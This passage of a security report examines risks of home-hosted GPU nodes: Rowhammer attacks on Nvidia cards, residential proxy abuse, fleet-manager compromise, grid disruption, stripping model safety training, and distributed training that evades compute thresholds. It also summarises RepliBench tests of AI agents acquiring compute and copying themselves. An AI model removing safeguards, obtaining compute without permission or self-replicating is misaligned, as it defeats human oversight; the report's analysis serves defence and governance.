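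The cards appear to protect each 16 bytes of data with one byte of ECC, which is enough to repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error somewhere else, in which case the GPU changes the wrong bit and continues with corrupted data.

With ECC on, four sections of an A6000's memory produced 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not repair, and one that it missed. The missed error led to root access even with the IOMMU on. With the IOMMU off, the detected errors were also useful to the attacker, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds before it shut down and the attacker needed less than one millisecond to take over the host.

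With ECC on, the researchers needed about four days to find suitable bits and then less than two minutes to use them. The bits differ from GPU to GPU, so a fleet manager could disrupt the search by moving each tenant to another GPU every day. A marketplace tenant, however, can often keep the same GPU for weeks.

It is easier for an attacker to simply disrupt service. Lin and colleagues could crash the A6000 about once an hour, and estimate that this would take a cloud server offline for 5.5 hours a day. The GPU replaces damaged memory rows with spares, but after nine serious errors in one section it reports itself as eligible for warranty replacement. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. Data center staff can replace the card on site, but SPAN would have to send a technician to a house.

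The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that the attack gives root access on all four cards even with ECC enabled. But the researchers showed this only on the A6000, because their cloud provider didn't let them enable ECC on the other three.

Nvidia published new guidance in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for research, it recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing how tenants share GPUs. Nvidia also recommends its data center products where security matters more. Because the problem lies in the memory chips, a driver update alone can't fully fix it.

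### What applies to the RTX PRO 6000

Nobody has publicly shown a Rowhammer attack on an RTX PRO 6000. Its GDDR7 memory is newer than the GDDR6 in the vulnerable cards and has some error correction inside the chips. GPUThor also failed on every newer card its makers tried, including several with GDDR6, but they didn't test any with GDDR7. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* says Nvidia's GDDR7 gaming cards seem safe from the attacks published in the spring.

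This is encouraging but is not proof. ITdaily's *Nvidia GPUs Vulnerable to Bitflip Attack; Enabling ECC Helps* reports that Nvidia's 2025 advice to turn on ECC also covered the Blackwell RTX PRO cards. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* says that Blackwell cards with error correction inside the memory chips turn it on automatically. But researchers have already defeated similar protection in DDR5 server memory.

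MIG might help because it gives each part of the GPU its own memory, and Rowhammer affects only rows close together in the same chip. But it might not stop an attacker from corrupting his own page tables. GPUBreach lists its attack's effect as unknown under both MIG and Nvidia's confidential computing mode. In its current form, the attack doesn't work when several virtual GPUs take turns on one card, because Nvidia disables a feature the attack needs.

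The card's memory encryption could also help, but that depends on the method, which Nvidia hasn't disclosed. If the encryption mixes each block of data thoroughly, one flipped bit garbles the whole block when it is decrypted. That might crash the GPU, but an attacker would find it hard to control the result. With some other methods, one flipped bit changes only one bit of the decrypted data.

| Flaw | Affected products | Result | Fix | RTX PRO 6000 |
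|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeftoverLocals (2024) | Some AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination GPUs | Reading another user's leftover data | Updates from the makers | Not affected, as far as known |
| Container Toolkit flaws (2024 and 2025) | Servers with old versions of Nvidia's toolkit | Control of the host | Updating the toolkit | Affected if the operator hasn't updated |
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | Damage to AI models | ECC | Not shown |
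| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 with ECC off | Stolen keys and weights, and root access | ECC | Not shown |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge (2026) | GDDR6 cards, including the RTX A6000 | Access to GPU memory, and root access with the IOMMU off | ECC and the IOMMU | Not shown |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | Root access, shown with ECC on only for the A6000 | No complete fix; ECC and the IOMMU reduce the risk | Not tested |

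An attacker who gets root on a node has about as much control over its software as a dishonest marketplace host does. Confidential computing should still keep the attacker from reading other tenants' protected virtual machines, but it doesn't protect the household's own devices, which may be connected to the same router.

### The household's network

Many home networks let any device contact every other device. If a node joins such a network, an intruder who controls the node can look for an old camera, a shared folder or a work laptop with a known flaw. An infected laptop could attack the node in the same way.

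Saquella recommends separate firewalls, a separate internet connection where possible, and virtual local area networks (VLANs). With VLANs, the network equipment labels traffic by group and blocks traffic between groups unless a rule allows it. That equipment must be outside the node, because an intruder with root could change any rule stored on the node.

It isn't clear whether SPAN's node would share an internet line with the family, but it might, because SPAN's offer to households includes internet service. Sharing a line could be safe with proper separation, but SPAN hasn't described any. A second line would be easier to explain to a worried homeowner but would add to the monthly cost.

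Marketplace hosts are more exposed because the machine they rent out may be the family's gaming PC, with tax returns and saved passwords on the same disk. A tenant who escapes from a container could reach those files without breaking into another device.

### Why criminals want a home's internet address

Websites often distrust traffic from data centers because so much automated abuse comes from there. Traffic from a home address looks like an ordinary customer's, and blocking it may lock out a real family. Criminals therefore pay for residential proxies, services that relay their traffic through other people's home connections.

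The US Justice Department announced in May 2024 that it had taken down one such network, 911 S5. Its malware had spread through free VPN programs and gave criminals access to more than 19 million internet addresses, about 614,000 of them in the United States. Customers had used them for fraud, bomb threats and the exchange of child abuse material. In 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, which had infected more than 10 million Android devices, many of them cheap TV boxes. In January 2026 Google moved against IPIDEA, a large proxy network, after seeing more than 550 of the threat groups it tracks use the network's addresses in a single week.

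A fleet of 8,000 nodes would add little to a market with millions of addresses, but each node has a fast connection, runs constantly and belongs to a household with no reason to check what it is doing. The attacker might not need to hack anything, because a tenant with normal internet access could relay traffic through the node.

SPAN could prevent this by sending all tenants' traffic through an encrypted tunnel to its own servers, so that the traffic would appear to come from SPAN's address instead of the family's. Inference needs few outside connections, so the node could also block all others. The tunnel would add some delay, which matters much more for cloud gaming than for a chatbot.

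### If police trace a crime to the house

When police trace a crime to an internet address, they usually ask the internet provider for the customer's name. If that customer is the homeowner, investigators may begin at the house. Saquella warns that hosts could face subpoenas, forensic examination of their devices and demands to preserve evidence.

Something similar has happened to volunteers for Tor, a network that hides its users' identities by relaying their traffic. In March 2016, Seattle police searched the home of a couple who ran a Tor relay, after tracing child abuse material to their address. The police found none and made no arrests, according to the Seattle newspaper The Stranger. The couple could explain to the officers what a relay was, but a family that hosts a node to get cheaper electricity might struggle to explain what it does.

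A host who neither knew about a crime nor took part in it would normally have a strong defense, though it would be better if the host never had to use it. If SPAN held the internet account in its own name or routed the traffic through its own servers, investigators would probably contact SPAN first. SPAN would also need logs showing which tenant was using which node, because without them it could do little to clear the household.

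### What electricity data reveals

Saquella also worries that data from these systems could show when people are home. *Occupancy Detection from Electricity Consumption Data* (Kleiminger et al., 2013) compared detailed electricity readings from five households with records of when someone was there. Using the readings, the researchers' software could tell with more than 80% accuracy whether a home was occupied.

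They used electricity meters, but SPAN's panel measures each circuit separately and in real time, so its data may distinguish the oven from the bedroom lights. The node adds a large, steady load, but this doesn't hide the family's habits, because the panel can subtract it.

SPAN needs some of this data to avoid overloading the house. The fleet manager needs much less, perhaps only the number of kilowatts available for the next few minutes. Tenants should get none of it. A tenant whose job suddenly moves to another node could still guess that something had happened to the power, but that would be weak evidence about whether anyone was home, especially because the battery covers most short peaks.

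A burglar has easier ways to tell whether one family is away, so the greater danger is the theft of a database that shows when thousands of homes are empty. Each of those homes has 16 GPUs on the wall. An attacker who controlled the fleet manager might also be able to watch the side yard through the node's security camera.

### One manager for every node

An attacker who takes over one node controls 16 GPUs. An attacker with an administrator's account at XSOL, SPAN's fleet manager, might control all 128,000 GPUs in a fleet of 8,000 nodes. SPAN presumably also uses XSOL, or something like it, to install updates.

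A stolen signing key could be worse, because an attacker could use it to sign their own software. A node should check the operator's digital signature before it installs an update, but the attacker's update would pass that check, and secure boot would accept it too. Attestation would report that the software had changed, but this helps tenants only if they compare the report with a list of approved software that the attacker can't edit.

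Saquella cites the attack on SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence got into the company's build system and added a back door to its product. They didn't have to steal the signing key, because SolarWinds signed the altered updates itself. About 18,000 customers installed them in 2020, and the attack did not become public until December.

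The hackers exploited far fewer victims, roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies by the White House's count. Saquella's description of thousands of infiltrated organizations is therefore too strong if it means that the hackers actively worked inside all of them. But they could choose from 18,000 organizations, and a home fleet would offer a similar choice among more uniform machines.

An attacker might be able to make XSOL shut down the fleet without controlling XSOL, by having SPAN's cloud service send it false reports. According to Rao and Lander, XSOL gets its information about power cuts, requests from utilities and safety problems at each house from that service.

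### Does spreading out the nodes remove single points of failure?

Rao and Lander are right that a distributed fleet has far fewer single points of failure among its buildings. A fire, flood or cut cable at one house affects one node in 8,000, while the same event could stop a whole data center.

The argument doesn't work for software that every node shares. If each node has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, independent of the others, a fleet of 8,000 would have about 80 break-ins a year, and almost never more than 120. If instead no node can be broken into on its own, but the fleet manager has a 1% yearly chance of a compromise that exposes all of them, the long-run average is still 80 nodes a year. But all 8,000 would be exposed at once, about once a century.

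Large cloud companies also depend on central software, but recovery would be harder for SPAN. If malicious firmware stopped the nodes from accepting remote commands, someone would have to visit every house. A technician repairing four nodes a day would need 2,000 working days, and a team of 50 would need about two months.

### Switching 100 megawatts

An attacker who controls the fleet manager also controls how much power its 8,000 nodes draw, which is 100 megawatts when all of them run at full power. The attacker could turn all the nodes off at once, or turn them on when the grid is short of power.

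A grid has to match supply and demand from second to second. If demand suddenly rises, the generators slow down slightly and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 60 hertz. If demand drops, the frequency rises. Generators correct small changes automatically, but a large enough change can make equipment disconnect to avoid damage.

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated attacks that used hacked air conditioners and water heaters. In a small model based on the western US grid, a 30% rise in demand made all the generators disconnect. That took about 90,000 air conditioners, or 90 megawatts, which is the full power of 7,200 XFRA nodes. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% rise set off a chain of failures that cut off 86% of demand. That took 210,000 air conditioners, which use as much power as about 16,800 nodes.

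The first of these results is less alarming than it sounds because the model was tiny compared with the real western grid, which supplies more than 160 gigawatts at its peak. A 30% rise in demand on that grid would be at least 48 gigawatts, the load of 3.8 million nodes.

The Polish result is harder to dismiss, but it depends on which power lines were already close to their limits. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) examined similar attacks on a North American grid model with more than 5,000 connection points. The model included the automatic protections that real grids use, such as cutting off some customers to save the rest. The attacks could split the grid and force controlled power cuts, but the protections prevented a total blackout in a wide range of cases.

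There is also evidence from a real accident. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia caused data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts to switch to their own backup power almost at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, reported that the frequency rose to 60.047 hertz. The grid stayed up. If the effect scales with size, a sudden loss of 100 megawatts would move the frequency by

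0.047 × 100 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 0.003 hertz

That is too small for anyone to notice. Matching the Virginia event would take 120,000 nodes, or about a year and a half of installations at SPAN's planned rate.

A cleverer attacker could switch the nodes on and off in time with the grid's natural oscillations. Large grids oscillate slightly at certain frequencies, and pushes at the right moments make the oscillation larger, as on a playground swing. In January 2019, a faulty controller at a Florida power plant made its output rise and fall by about 200 megawatts every four seconds. NERC found that the oscillation spread across the whole eastern grid and lasted 18 minutes. It caused no blackout, but an attacker with 16,000 nodes could produce an oscillation of the same size and deliberately keep it going.

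SPAN also controls its customers' panels, which can switch a home's other circuits. If a house uses 80 amps at its peak, that is 19 kilowatts on top of the node's load. An attacker who controlled both the nodes and the panels could therefore cut off about 32 kilowatts per house, or 250 megawatts across 8,000 houses. SPAN also has customers with panels but no node.

Local damage would take far fewer machines. Rich Brown, a former energy researcher at Berkeley Lab, told Scientific American that utilities rely on households using power at different times, and that distributed data centers could remove some of that variation. Tianqiao Zhao, who studies power systems at the University of Texas at Arlington, told CBS News that one unit would hardly affect the grid, but hundreds or thousands together might be hard to manage. Neither Brown nor Zhao was discussing hackers. SPAN replied that its software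 would monitor each home and reduce the nodes' power when the grid is under stress.

An attacker would take over the SPAN software that limits how much power the nodes draw. Suppose a 50-kilowatt transformer serves five new houses, each with a node. At full power, the nodes alone draw 62.5 kilowatts. SPAN's panels have a local safety switch that works without the internet, but it protects the house, not the transformer. The transformer could overheat while each house stays well within its own limit. A utility that knows about the nodes can install a larger transformer. If it relies on SPAN's software instead, an attacker could leave the street without power on a hot evening.

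## What harm could be done with the computing power itself?

Someone who controls a node can profit without stealing or damaging anything, by using its GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, guess passwords or run AI models. At the guessed price of $1.25 per GPU-hour, the full output of an XFRA node is worth $20 an hour, or about $175,000 a year.

A host could divert the GPUs to his own work, a tenant could rent them and hide the purpose, and an intruder could use them without paying. The operator knows the host's address and has at least a payment record for the tenant, but may not know that the intruder exists.

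### What a host could earn by diverting the GPUs

People who look after powerful computers have used them for their own purposes before. In February 2018, Russian authorities detained engineers at the nuclear research center in Sarov for trying to mine cryptocurrency on its supercomputer.

Someone who rents out their own GPU through a marketplace is free to use it as they like, and wrongs a tenant only if they use time the tenant has paid for. A resident who houses a node owned by an operator would have to get control of its software before they could use its computing power.

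Mining cryptocurrency would probably earn him less than he hoped. Miners earn it by having their machines solve computing puzzles. Ethereum, once the main source of income for GPU miners, stopped using them in September 2022, and a powerful gaming card has since typically earned around a dollar a day. At that rate, a node would earn $16 a day and use 300 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which cost about $51 at 17 cents each.

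Mining on a node is therefore profitable only if someone else pays for the electricity, which might be the case for a household that pays SPAN a fixed monthly fee. But the resident could make up to $480 a day by secretly renting out the GPUs, 30 times as much as from mining.

### Mining on hijacked AI servers

Intruders don't pay for the electricity they use, and they have mined cryptocurrency on a large scale. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign against servers running Ray, free software that spreads AI work across many machines. Ray accepts jobs without a password because its developers expect owners to keep it on a closed network, but many owners connect it to the internet. An earlier wave of attacks ran from September 2023 to March 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). The newer campaign may have begun in September 2024 and was still active in November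 2025.

One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines, and Lumelsky and Elbaz value its computing power at $4 million a year. Renting 23 XFRA nodes nonstop for a year would cost about the same at the guessed price. The attackers earned much less, because mining brings in only a small fraction of what the same hardware costs to rent.

The campaign's total size is less certain. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, but some were decoys set up by security researchers, and only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or hijacked. Their employer, Oligo Security, sells protection against such attacks.

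To stay hidden, the attackers used only about 60% of a machine's processing capacity and gave the mining program the name of an ordinary system process. On one machine, Ray's display showed GPU use at 0% while the miner occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. An operator therefore can't rely on monitoring software that runs on the hijacked machine.

SPAN has a better check available because its electrical panel measures the node's power use from outside the node. If the node is drawing 10 kilowatts when the fleet manager has assigned it no work, something is wrong. To hide mining, an intruder would have to falsify the panel's data too, or mine only while paying customers kept the GPUs partly busy.

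Blocking the attackers' accounts did little to stop them. They were distributing their program from GitLab, which removed their account on 5 November. They moved to GitHub within days, and when GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they had a new account there within two hours.

The victim may also suffer worse harm than the mining. The attackers took database passwords and used the hijacked machines to attack websites and search for more victims. One server gave access to 240 gigabytes of a company's source code, models and data. An operator that finds a miner on a node should assume that the intruder could also have copied the weights.

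### Guessing passwords

A well-run website stores a fingerprint of each password, called a hash, instead of the password itself. The hash is easy to compute from the password but infeasible to reverse. A thief who steals a list of hashes can still guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match, a task GPUs are very good at.

Password cracking on rented GPUs has long been cheap. In 2010 the security researcher Thomas Roth recovered 14 short passwords in 49 minutes on GPUs rented from Amazon for about $2.

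How much a node would help depends on the type of hash. In published tests, an RTX 4090 gaming card makes nearly 300 billion guesses a second against NTLM, an old format that Windows still uses. An American keyboard can type 95 characters, counting capitals and the space, so an eight-character password has 95⁸, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁵, possibilities. Sixteen such cards would try them all in about 24 minutes. One card would need a little over six hours, so the node would save a criminal about six hours.

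The same card makes only about 6,000 guesses a second against bcrypt, a password hash designed to be slow, at a common setting. Sixteen such cards would need more than 2,000 years to try every eight-character password, though they would still guess a common password quickly because attackers try those first. Websites can therefore protect their users far more by choosing a better hash than operators can by policing 16 GPUs.

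### Running models without safeguards

Companies that offer closed models can refuse harmful requests and ban customers who keep making them. Someone who downloads a public model and runs it on a rented GPU is not supervised in this way. The developer may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but that training is easy to undo. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov removed the safety training from a Llama model with 70 billion weights in 30 minutes on a single GPU.

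Offenders already use public models to make images of child sexual abuse. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted in one month on a single dark-web forum. Its analysts examined about 11,000 and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under UK law. If a gaming card takes ten seconds to make an image, one card could match that forum's 20,254 images in less than three days. Video takes much more computation, so a node with 96-gigabyte GPUs would help an offender more with video than with images. The foundation found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

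Fraud takes even less hardware. WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals could subscribe to in 2023 for writing fraudulent emails, was reportedly based on GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 12 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary gaming graphics card.

Criminals have also stolen access to better models. Microsoft took legal action against a group it calls Storm-2139, which used customers' stolen credentials to get into its AI service. Members resold the access with instructions for getting around the safeguards, and the buyers made fake intimate images of celebrities, among other things. An intruder on a home node could sell access to its models in the same way.

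A criminal can already rent the equivalent of a whole node for $480 a day, so hijacking one makes hardly any new crime possible. A hijacked node is attractive mainly because it is free and requires no account or payment that investigators could trace.

### Identity checks on renters

Banks must verify their customers' identities, a practice known as know-your-customer (KYC). In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for American cloud companies and their foreign resellers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security compared the proposal with existing rules in other industries and cited fraud, theft and terrorism among the risks.

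Each provider would have had to run a program for identifying its customers and report any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that the proposal defined cloud services very broadly, required audits, and carried civil and criminal penalties. It would probably have covered an operator like SPAN, and perhaps the marketplaces too.

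As far as is publicly known, the rule never took effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the rule was based on two executive orders, one from the last days of Donald Trump's first term and one from Joe Biden. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the part about AI training. The part about identity is based mainly on Trump's order, so a later administration could revive it more easily.

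Without a legal duty, providers set their own rules. Large cloud companies usually give a new account few or no GPUs until they approve a higher limit. Marketplaces tend to ask for less. On Vast.ai, customers have generally been able to start with an email address and a small balance prepaid by card or cryptocurrency. A card payment is somewhat traceable because a bank has checked the cardholder, but a cryptocurrency payment may not be traceable at all.

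SPAN plans to sell much of its capacity through cloud companies, so it may never learn who the final tenant is. It could require those companies by contract to check identities and keep records. That would help the police after a crime, but a careful criminal can pass the checks with a stolen passport or a shell company, and an intruder would bypass them entirely.

An AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own, could in principle rent or hijack computing power without permission. The UK AI Security Institute tests for this with RepliBench, a set of tasks such as setting up cloud servers, obtaining money and passing identity checks. In December 2025, the institute reported that models' success rate on these tasks had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60%. It had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously, and it thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in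 the real world, where an agent would have to complete many steps in a row without detection. More capable models have come out since, so that assessment may already be out of date.

### What an operator can see

An operator may know a tenant's name without knowing what the tenant is doing. Monfared and colleagues point out that the usual tools for sharing a GPU hide much of its low-level activity from the operator, and that attestation identifies software without showing how it uses the chip.

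An operator that offers confidential computing deliberately gives up the ability to inspect a tenant's files and memory, whether the tenant is a hospital or a fraudster. Allen and colleagues note that even the program itself can stay hidden.

The operator can still see how many GPUs a tenant rents, how much power they draw and how much data goes in and out. These give some clues:

| Work | Power use | Network traffic |
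|---|---|---|
| Answering users' requests | Rises and falls with demand | Small and frequent |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Constant and high | Very little |
| Password cracking | Constant and high | Very little after the list arrives |
| Training across several sites | High, with regular pauses | Large bursts at regular intervals |

Such clues would help an operator find an intruder, because any heavy use of an unrented GPU is suspicious. They are much less useful for detecting misuse by a paying tenant. Scientific simulation can look just like password cracking, and a model produces the same traffic whether the emails it writes are fraudulent or honest.

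The proposed US rule would have made it hard to settle whether an operator knew about a customer's training run. According to Gibson Dunn, a provider's "knowledge" of a run included awareness of a high probability that it was happening, which authorities could infer from willful blindness. An operator could truthfully say it had no way to read a protected job. But if one foreign customer had rented 500 nodes for six months, prosecutors might ask why the operator had not questioned the purpose.

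### The privacy case against inspection

Inspecting customers' jobs would expose the prompts, documents and weights that confidential computing is meant to protect. Monfared and colleagues, who favor better monitoring, accept that it must not reveal customers' models, training data or program logic. An operator that scanned every job would also have to store some of what it found, and a burglar or dishonest employee could steal those records.

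Scanning is also inefficient when crimes are rare. Suppose one job in 10,000 is criminal, and a scanner catches 99% of criminal jobs but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million jobs, it would flag 99 criminal jobs and 9,999 legitimate ones. Staff would have to look through about 100 innocent people's work for every criminal job they found.

Identity checks also put customers' privacy at risk, because a company that collects passport scans becomes a target for identity thieves. Some people have good reasons to rent computing power anonymously, such as a journalist analyzing leaked documents. The case for anonymity is weaker when the fleet is on other people's houses, because the police may come to a household's door if they trace a crime to its address.

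As a compromise, the operator could restrict which programs a tenant may run but leave the tenant's prompts private. It would accept only approved programs, confirm with attestation that one of them is running, and require each program to contain its own filter against abuse. This could work for a chatbot service built on a few known models, but a tenant who needs to run his own program would have to go elsewhere. The filter would also make mistakes, though no human would have to read the results.

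The operator can identify the largest jobs from rental records alone. A frontier training run uses so many GPUs for so long that it is easy to recognize, unless the developer splits it among many accounts and sites.

### Why home connections are slow for training

Governments can keep track of AI training partly because it happens in a few very large buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes these buildings as an attractive point of control because they are easy to detect and few organizations own them. If thousands of houses could do the same work, governments would lose some of that control.

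In ordinary training, each machine processes a different batch of text and works out how it would adjust every weight in the model. The machines then average their adjustments before any of them starts the next batch. For a model with 72 billion weights, at 32 bits per adjustment, each machine sends 288 gigabytes after every batch. This takes about six seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link in a data center. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites speed tests that put the average American home's upload speed at 57 megabits a second. At that speed, sending the same data would take more than 11 hours.

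Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way over 60-megabit connections would take about 5,000 years.

Low-communication training cuts the traffic between sites. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many batches, then shares only the total change. The copies drift apart in the meantime, which makes the averaged model somewhat worse, so the sites can't wait too long to share.

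The sites can also compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. They divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Every number took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so the traffic shrank by a factor of

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Each site saved what it had left out and added that to the next round, so small changes weren't lost for good. The sites exchanged data once every 30 batches, which brought the total reduction to more than 4,000-fold.

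Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of data exchange, with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second and uploads to 110. Those speeds are hard to reconcile with the compression figure. Even after compression, each site had to send about 2 gigabytes per round, which takes over two minutes at 110 megabits a second, and downloading the contributions of 19 others would take ten minutes at 500. Some connections were probably faster than stated, which makes the result weaker evidence about home internet than it seems.

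An XFRA node on an average American internet connection would need roughly 20 minutes for the same exchange. Its computation would take about 45 minutes per round, longer than at the sites in that project. Its GPUs would therefore be busy about two thirds of the time, which is inefficient but workable.

### The largest runs over the internet

Computation for training is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. A common estimate is

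computation ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. At most 20 sites contributed to each round, and each site was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data center GPUs. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, and they could join without anyone's approval. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion weights, was trained across up to 14 sites.

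| Training run or threshold | Computation in FLOP | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | One eighth |
| Consilience 40B | About 3 × 10²³ | Three fifths |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | The same |
| Limit in a proposed international treaty | 10²⁴ | 2 times |
| EU AI Act, safety evaluations | 10²⁵ | 21 times |
| GPT-4, estimated | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 44 times |
| GPT-5, estimated | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 138 times |
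| California's SB 53, transparency and incident reports | 10²⁶ | 208 times |

On standard tests, Covenant-72B did about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Covenant-72B was therefore years behind the best models when it came out. Epoch AI estimated that frontier models such as Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much computation as the largest training runs conducted over the internet before Covenant-72B.

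Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* claims that distributed training has since reached models with a hundred billion weights. The other projects put a full copy of the model at every site, while Macrocosmos' system splits the layers among machines. That could matter for homes, because it lets small machines help train a large model. The claim is the company's own, and a larger model doesn't necessarily take more computation to train, because the amount also depends on the number of tokens.

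The computing power used to train AI models over the internet has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates continued, but doubts that this will happen this decade because small projects would struggle to gather enough GPUs. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak rate, roughly as much as it took to train GPT-4.

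### Would one node count as a cluster?

Proposals to regulate computing power often measure it in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would do the same amount of work. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's specifications imply about 500 trillion for an RTX PRO 6000, without a shortcut that skips zeros. An XFRA node therefore equals

16 × 500 ÷ 990 ≈ 8 H100s

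This somewhat overstates how useful the node is for training, because H100 servers have much faster connections between GPUs. The 100-home pilot would come to about 800 H100 equivalents, and a fleet of 8,000 nodes to about 65,000.

The strictest proposal Rahman discusses is a 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require registration of any cluster above 16 H100 equivalents. A single XFRA node has half that capacity, so it would not have to be registered unless the rule treated the whole fleet as one cluster.

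Rahman recommends adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, because sites with more memory can train larger models. The limit counts only high-bandwidth memory, the type in data center GPUs. Rahman chose that wording partly to exempt rendering farms, and assumed that machines with other types of memory would fall well below the limit anyway. But an XFRA home node has 1,536 gigabytes, and the limit would not cover it because its RTX PRO 6000 GPUs use GDDR7.

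The earlier American reporting rule would have missed home fleets for another reason. It covered clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second whose parts were connected at more than 300 gigabits a second, which is far faster than any home internet line.

### Could a fleet train a large model unnoticed?

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict limits on advanced AI. He simulated a developer who has up to two years to train a model across many small sites, each below the 16-H100 threshold and with a 100-megabit connection.

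| Computation to reach | Sites needed | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

These sites use faster GPUs than an XFRA node. If XFRA nodes ran at 40% of their peak speed, a typical rate for training, the 100-home pilot could match the computation used to train Covenant-72B in 17 days if none of its work were wasted, or in about five weeks if half were. A fleet of 8,000 nodes could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months at the efficiency Rahman found for his largest network, provided it did nothing else. Renting the fleet for that long would cost about $440 million at the guessed price.

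The resulting model would be worse than one trained with the same amount of computation in a single data center. Small sites can't hold a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for much longer than is ideal. Rahman estimates that his 10²⁶ run would produce a model no better than one trained efficiently in a single data center with a fifth of the computation.

His figures are also uncertain at that scale, because the experiments behind them used at most 16 copies of a model with at most 16 billion weights, and he extrapolates to up to 250 times more copies. He is more confident that distributed runs can cross the lower thresholds, which seems right because Covenant-72B came within about a factor of two of the lowest one.

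The EU and Californian thresholds depend on total computation, wherever it takes place, so spreading out the GPUs doesn't exempt a developer from the law. It would give a secret developer a better chance of going unnoticed, and Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would help much to detect one. His networks can cross 10²⁵ FLOP with less than 40 megabits a second per site, and the developer can encrypt the traffic and make its timing irregular.

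However, a commercial home fleet would be a poor place to hide. The operator knows where every node is and who pays for it, and its installers and engineers could all report a suspicious customer. Rahman considers whistleblowers one of the best defenses because a network of hundreds of sites needs far more staff than one building. Someone with $31 million would probably be safer putting their own GPUs in rented offices.

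Home nodes are better suited to a later stage of training, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Most of the work is writing the attempts, which is ordinary inference and needs little communication between sites. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes this way, and that the machines writing attempts did four times as much computing as those adjusting the weights. A fleet could contribute to a frontier model without its operator being able to tell those requests from others.

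## Which safeguards could make an unguarded site acceptable, and for which work?

For decades, companies have kept secrets inside devices in places they don't control. Examples include payment terminals on shop counters, cash machines in gas stations, and television decoders in homes, where the owner might want to watch channels without paying. These devices have a much longer record than home GPU nodes, and that record shows which safeguards have worked.

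### Payment terminals

A payment terminal holds the keys that encrypt customers' PINs. Its likely attackers are dishonest shop staff, customers left alone with it, and criminals posing as service engineers.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022) requires a payment terminal to stop working and erase its sensitive data as soon as someone breaks into it, whether with a drill, a laser, a solvent or a tool pushed through a ventilation opening. The terminal must also test itself at startup and at least once a day. Laboratories score each possible attack by the time, skill and equipment it takes. The council accepts that enough time and effort will defeat virtually any barrier, so it aims to make fraud rarer and limit the damage.

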